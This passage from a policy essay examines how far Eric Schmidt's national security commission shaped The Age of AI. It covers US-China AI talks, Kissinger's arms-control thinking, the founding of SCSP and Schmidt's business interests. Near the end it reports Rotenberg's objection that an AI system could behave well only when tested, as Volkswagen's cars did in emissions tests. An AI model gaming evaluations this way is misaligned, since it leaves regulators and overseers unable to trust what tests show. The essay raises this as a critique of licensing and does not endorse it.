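A defender of the slide could reply that talk of restraint is compatible with racing. The superpowers negotiated limits on nuclear missiles while improving them. Both texts call for the United States to stay ahead while it negotiates, although the book's authors are less sure what a lead is worth. In *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security*, Schmidt writes that the most dangerous aspects of the rivalries with China and Russia "must be managed to avoid disastrous conflicts". In the next sentence, he calls for strengthening America's innovation economy to "stay ahead" of China.

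The reply is correct but limited. Schmidt's commission also proposed talks with Beijing in chapter 4 of its report, and nobody concludes from that chapter that the commission had given up the race with China. The arms control passages in *The Age of AI* therefore don't show that the book rejects the framing of the two countries as rivals.

But racing also makes restraint harder. The commissioners warn that competition may push states to field untested systems and to prefer designs that react faster, which would leave less time for human oversight. They wanted to discuss these dangers, among others, with Beijing. If only the United States adopted the proposal in The Age of AI to slow decisions down, it would be at a disadvantage to China, so the book calls for adversaries to agree on the mechanism.

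### What became of the proposals

The nuclear pledge has fared best. The Biden administration committed to keeping a human "in the loop" in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima, affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commissioners had doubted that China would make such a commitment. As they expected, nobody can verify it, and it doesn't give leaders more time to decide.

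Official talks on AI have been slower. The United States and China held talks in Geneva in May 2024, and two years later, at a summit in Beijing, they agreed to a new round on AI safety, according to Chow's (2026) *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The new talks began as part of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry announced in September 2026 that the two sides had held the first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

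During Xi's state visit to the United States that month, the governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. This is Beijing's account, as reported in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

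Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described the plans for the November round in Shenzhen in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two countries would keep competing, but they would share testing methods and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents. The channel could help in an emergency, but it lacks the rules of conduct that the commissioners wanted in an incidents agreement. They had also wanted military and security officials to take part, whereas the 2026 dialogue grew out of trade talks.

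In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson saw "little sign of an AI arms control agreement" between the United States and China. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) argues for a new détente based on such an agreement. The agreements announced in September provide for talks and incident reporting but set no limits on weapons.

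## Shared people, shared drafts and business interests

The best evidence that the commission influenced *The Age of AI* is in the book's acknowledgments, where the authors write that Robert Work, the commission's vice chair, and Yll Bajraktari, its executive director, "commented on drafts of the security chapter". That is chapter 5, which contains the discussion of the race for strategic advantage, the warning against a halt and the arms control proposals. Whittaker and Suchman do not mention the acknowledgments, which would have supported their case better than most of what they quote.

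Schmidt had known Bajraktari for years. According to *The Bridge Builder*, Northrop's (2022) profile for The Wire China, they met while Schmidt was chairing the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon. Work was then deputy secretary of defence, and Bajraktari worked for him. Schmidt later hired Bajraktari to run the commission's staff.

But people who comment on a draft do not decide what goes into it. The acknowledgments give no detail, so Work and Bajraktari may have reshaped the argument or only corrected facts. At least one error remained in the chapter, the claim that the United States hopes nobody will possess weapons that decide to kill on their own. Work had held the office that could waive the Pentagon's review of such weapons in an emergency. Perhaps he never saw the passage, let it stand, or objected and was overruled, but he does not seem to have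 controlled the chapter.

The commission's ideas could have reached the book through Schmidt, and some of them may have been his originally. The Electronic Privacy Information Center sued the commission for its records, and the emails published by EPIC (2021) include one from August 2019 in which Schmidt sends Bajraktari and Work his comments on a "Beliefs document". He passes on a friend's view that Western societies are increasingly reluctant to use advanced computing, while people in China broadly support it.

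Chairing the commission may also have changed Schmidt's mind. As Google's chief executive, he had wanted the company to stay in China even after a major cyberattack in 2009, because he hoped to help the country become more open. Northrop dates his change of mind to between 2018 and 2021, roughly the commission's lifetime, and thinks China's stated goals strongly influenced him. Congress did not name China when it set up the commission, but the commission's final report names China more than 600 times. By August 2020, Schmidt and the political scientist Graham Allison were warning in Project Syndicate that too many Americans wrongly thought their country's technological supremacy was unassailable. Two years as chair very likely influenced what Schmidt brought to the book. Still, he was one of three authors, and it is hard to separate what he learned at the commission from what he could have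 read in a newspaper.

### Kissinger's earlier case for restraint

The claim that the commission influenced the book is weakest for the arms control passages, because Kissinger was arguing for restraint before the commission existed. His *World Order* (2014) has about twenty pages on computers and the internet. Adam Segal, in *Kissinger on Cyberspace*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that Kissinger expected competition in cyberspace to threaten international order, because governments could not easily judge each other's capabilities or tell war from peace. Kissinger wanted states to combine deterrence with mutual restraint and confidence-building measures, which make rivals less likely to misread each other.

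He also saw that states cannot agree on rules unless they understand what each side can do, and that the major powers do not want to reveal their offensive weapons. He noted that Washington did not seem ready to show the restraint it was asking of China. Chapter 5 of *The Age of AI* applies much of this to AI. The thinking behind it goes back to Kissinger's 1957 book *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*, which discusses deterrence and arms control.

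The conversations that led to *The Age of AI* began around 2016, two years before Congress created the commission, and produced articles in The Atlantic in 2018 and 2019. Kissinger said at MIT on 28 February 2019 that the "transparency that was essential for arms control" would be hard to establish for AI, according to The Tech's *Henry Kissinger speaks at College of Computing celebration* (2019). The commissioners made the same point about verification in their final report two years later.

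Kissinger also had direct contact with the commission. In November 2019 he spoke at its conference in Washington. Gizmodo's *Henry Kissinger Warns That AI Will Fundamentally Alter Human Consciousness* reports that he criticised AI developers there for not thinking through the implications of their work. Schmidt and Work later opened the commission's final report with Kissinger's dilemma of statecraft. So on strategy, the commission's leaders borrowed from Kissinger at least as visibly as he borrowed from them.

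Kissinger depended on others for his understanding of technology. He had described himself in *World Order* as "essentially ignorant" of the technical side, and The Sociable quotes him telling the 2019 conference that Schmidt "was kind enough to introduce me" to AI researchers. But that help came from Schmidt himself, who knew such people long before he chaired the commission.

### Schmidt without his co-authors

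A few months after the book came out, Schmidt covered much of the same ground alone in *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security*, an essay in the spring 2022 issue of *Daedalus*. Comparing the essay with the book is the closest thing available to a test of what Kissinger and Huttenlocher contributed.

Schmidt credits *The Age of AI* in two endnotes, one on network platforms and one on ways to reduce the risk of instability. His account of how platforms consolidate and may split users into separate blocs comes from chapter 4 of the book, and he also repeats its case for limits on military AI.

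He also repeats positions from the commission's final report that do not appear in the book's chapters on rivalry. He says that China "could surpass the United States" in AI within a decade and that America must stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. He argues that technology companies cannot match China's resources by themselves, so a tighter alignment of government and industry efforts is "needed to win". He recommends export controls, investment screening and the National AI Research Resource, the commission's plan to give researchers outside the leading companies and elite universities access to computing power and data.

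Schmidt's co-authors may have kept these positions out of the book, or he may not have pressed for them when writing with others. The difference is consistent with Kissinger's decades of work on how rivals could live with each other.

But there are other explanations. Recommendations such as a target in chip generations fit an essay about great power competition better than a book for general readers. Schmidt had also launched SCSP by then and may have had its programme in mind. Not everything in the essay that resembles the final report comes from it. Schmidt cites his own 2020 chapter for his plan to separate the two countries' technology sectors in some areas and keep them connected in others. Only the drafts of the book could show what, if anything, Kissinger and Huttenlocher took out.

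### After the book

If restraint had been Kissinger's contribution alone, one would expect Schmidt to drop it once they stopped writing together. He has not.

Kissinger kept writing about AI until his death in November 2023. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, published in Foreign Affairs the month before, Kissinger and Allison (2023) asked whether AI could erode the nuclear deterrents on which world order rests. He also worked with Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, on *Genesis*, which appeared in 2024. *Genesis* argues that Washington should negotiate with Beijing about the risks of AI, as it once kept talking to Moscow about nuclear weapons.

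Schmidt discussed *Genesis* with Allison at Harvard in November 2024. According to Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024), he described a close race in which a lead of a few months could widen. But he and Allison also called automatic weapon systems "the most obvious restriction that should be agreed to". Less than four years earlier, Schmidt's commission had opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, so he had moved part of the way towards the hope expressed in *The Age of AI*. But in the same conversation, with Ukraine's drones in mind, both men urged countries to rebuild their defences around autonomous systems.

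Since then Schmidt has sometimes stressed rivalry and sometimes restraint. In December 2024 *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, urged the United States to work with allies to "secure democratic advantage" in the most advanced AI. Three months later he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Fortune (2025) reports that they opposed a Manhattan Project-style government crash programme to build human-level AI and proposed deterrence, transparency and international cooperation. In 2014 Kissinger had recommended much the same combination for cyberspace.

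In May 2026 Schmidt told an SCSP audience that he and others in government had worked hard to keep AI chips out of China, but that the policy was beginning to fail. He said China was less than six months behind, and he disliked its promotion of open-source AI because the United States could not control it, according to ITHome's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源：不受我们控制，我很不喜欢* (2026). China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026) reports that by October he was saying the contest was not zero-sum and China was not America's enemy. China Daily is a Chinese state newspaper with its own reasons for picking out such remarks, but they are consistent with what he wrote in 2022 about cooperating with China where both sides benefit.

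### The launch of SCSP

The most suggestive evidence that the authors wrote the book to advance the commission's programme is the founding of SCSP a month before the book came out. SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021) names Bajraktari as chief executive and Work as a board member, so both men who commented on chapter 5 were leading SCSP by the time the book was published. The board also included Mac Thornberry, the congressman who had nominated Schmidt to the commission, and Nadia Schadlow, whom NSCAI's *Staff List* names as an outside contributor. SCSP's press contact, Tara Rigler, had done the same job for the commission.

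Kissinger's 1956 Rockefeller project was the model for SCSP, and he endorsed the new body in the press release, warning that without "deep analysis and urgent action" America's destiny "will be shaped for us". His warning is some evidence against the view that a cautious Kissinger restrained a combative Schmidt.

Whittaker and Suchman write in The American Prospect that SCSP launched "just in time to be central to a press tour" for the book. The timing was probably deliberate, but the book's authors had begun their conversations five years earlier, before the commission or SCSP existed. In the press release, Schmidt recounts his work on both government advisory bodies but does not mention the book.

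### Testing the three strategies

Whittaker and Suchman's case about purpose depends more on the three rhetorical strategies they find in the texts. One is to present the big companies' AI and computing power as critical national infrastructure. Chapter 4 offers some evidence of this. Whittaker and Suchman quote its description of platforms as providing a service on the scale of "a civilizational event", and Schmidt, in his solo version of the argument, writes that a successful platform may become "nationally indispensable". He means this partly as a warning, because a foreign government could threaten to withdraw the service. Governments also usually regulate indispensable services more closely, as they do with electricity and railways, so the description is not by itself an argument for leaving the companies alone.

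The commission's leaders shared some of the critics' concern about concentration. Schmidt and Work worry in their letter that "only a few big companies and powerful states" will be able to make the biggest breakthroughs. Their remedy included shared cloud computing, which the same few companies are most likely to supply.

### Who stood to gain

The charge of proposing remedies that enrich the industry is a poor fit for the book's chapters on rivalry, but Schmidt certainly had money at stake. Northrop reports that in 2022 he still owned about $5.3 billion of stock in Alphabet, Google's parent company. That autumn CNBC and Protocol published investigations of his other holdings, which Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022) summarised in a letter to the secretary of defence. Schmidt and his business partners had put more than $2 billion into companies focused on AI. His venture capital firm, Innovation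 Endeavors, had backed Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force selected for contracts worth up to $950 million. It had also backed Duality Technologies, which won contracts from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, while Schmidt was chairing the commission.

Schmidt had also invested personally in Beacon, a logistics company that uses AI. He disclosed this to the government, but the public learned of the investment only later. Warren wrote that his investments and the lack of public disclosure "create the appearance" of influence-peddling. She asked whether anyone had told him to recuse himself or sell, but made no finding of misconduct.

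Schmidt's spokesperson had answered similar allegations in Northrop's profile a few months earlier, calling him "a tireless advocate" for American competitiveness who had served under three presidents. The spokesperson added that Schmidt's charitable work complied with all legal and ethical requirements, but this did not fully address the question about investments. Northrop found no evidence that Google had received preferential treatment in contracts because of Schmidt.

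Critics have also pointed to an investment that could give Schmidt a reason to be softer on China. *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry*, by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, reports that in 2019 his private foundation put $17 million into a fund that the group links to Chinese technology. A spokesperson for the investment firm Hillhouse told Quartz that the portfolio behind the fund contained no Chinese AI companies. If the watchdog is right, Schmidt had money on both sides of the rivalry, so a critic could use his investments to explain either a hawkish book or a conciliatory one. That makes them a weak explanation for the book he helped write.

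Schmidt also had more direct ways to promote the commission's programme. In a later statement to the Senate, he repeated its $32 billion research proposal and openly attributed it to the commission. By Northrop's count, 54 pieces of legislation written by the commission had become law by June 2022. With this access, Schmidt had little need of The Age of AI to reach Congress, though a popular book can make the public more willing to accept what Congress does.

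### Regulation

Whittaker and Suchman's evidence is strongest for the remaining strategy, arguing against curbs on the companies. Chapter 4 of The Age of AI observes that American officials want strategic preeminence while critics want antitrust action at home, and that this "may push US development in conflicting directions". The book does not say that the antitrust cases should stop, but it suggests the idea. The observation suits the interests of Schmidt, a large shareholder in a company facing antitrust suits, and he repeated it almost word for word in Daedalus.

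Schmidt's other statements make his own preference fairly clear. In May 2023, he worried that early government rules are "always written in a restrictive way" and said he would much rather have an agreement among "the key players" (Fortune, 2023). He added that nobody outside the industry could understand what was possible. Henwood recalls in The Nation that when someone asked about AI and democracy at the book's event in December 2021, Schmidt soon turned to criticising Europe's fondness for regulation.

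The book is less hostile to regulation than Schmidt is. It calls for AI systems that people can audit, and it does not leave the rules for online content to companies alone. Rotenberg, who dislikes the book, notes in Issues in Science and Technology that it proposes licensing to check whether AI systems are proficient, and that it would deny AI-generated speech the protection given to democratic debate. It also acknowledges the European Union's work on a comprehensive AI law, which Schmidt had criticised, above all for trying to make AI transparent. Rotenberg thinks licensing is too weak, because a clever system could behave well only when tested, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. His objection is fair, but an author who wanted only to protect Google from government would have had no reason to propose licensing at all.

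Whittaker and Suchman also misread one of their quotations. They write in The American Prospect that The Age of AI calls technology whistleblowers "leakers and saboteurs", but the book uses the phrase in a discussion of cyber conflict that has nothing to do with employees who expose their companies. This removes the most striking evidence for their charge that the book treats dissent as treachery, although its line about ceding the future to the courageous still belittles people who would rather stop developing AI.

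Schmidt's business interests do not prove any argument in the book false. He might lose money if the United States halted work on AI, and he helped write that a halt would leave the world less balanced. Whether he is right depends on what other governments would do, which his shareholdings do not affect. His interests are a good reason to check his claims against evidence from people who do not share them. They matter most where checking is hard, as with his choice of examples, the policies he leaves out and his private advice to officials. On the commission, Moore and Horvitz could abstain from chapters that touched their employers' business, but an author cannot abstain from his own book, so readers have to allow for Schmidt's interests themselves.
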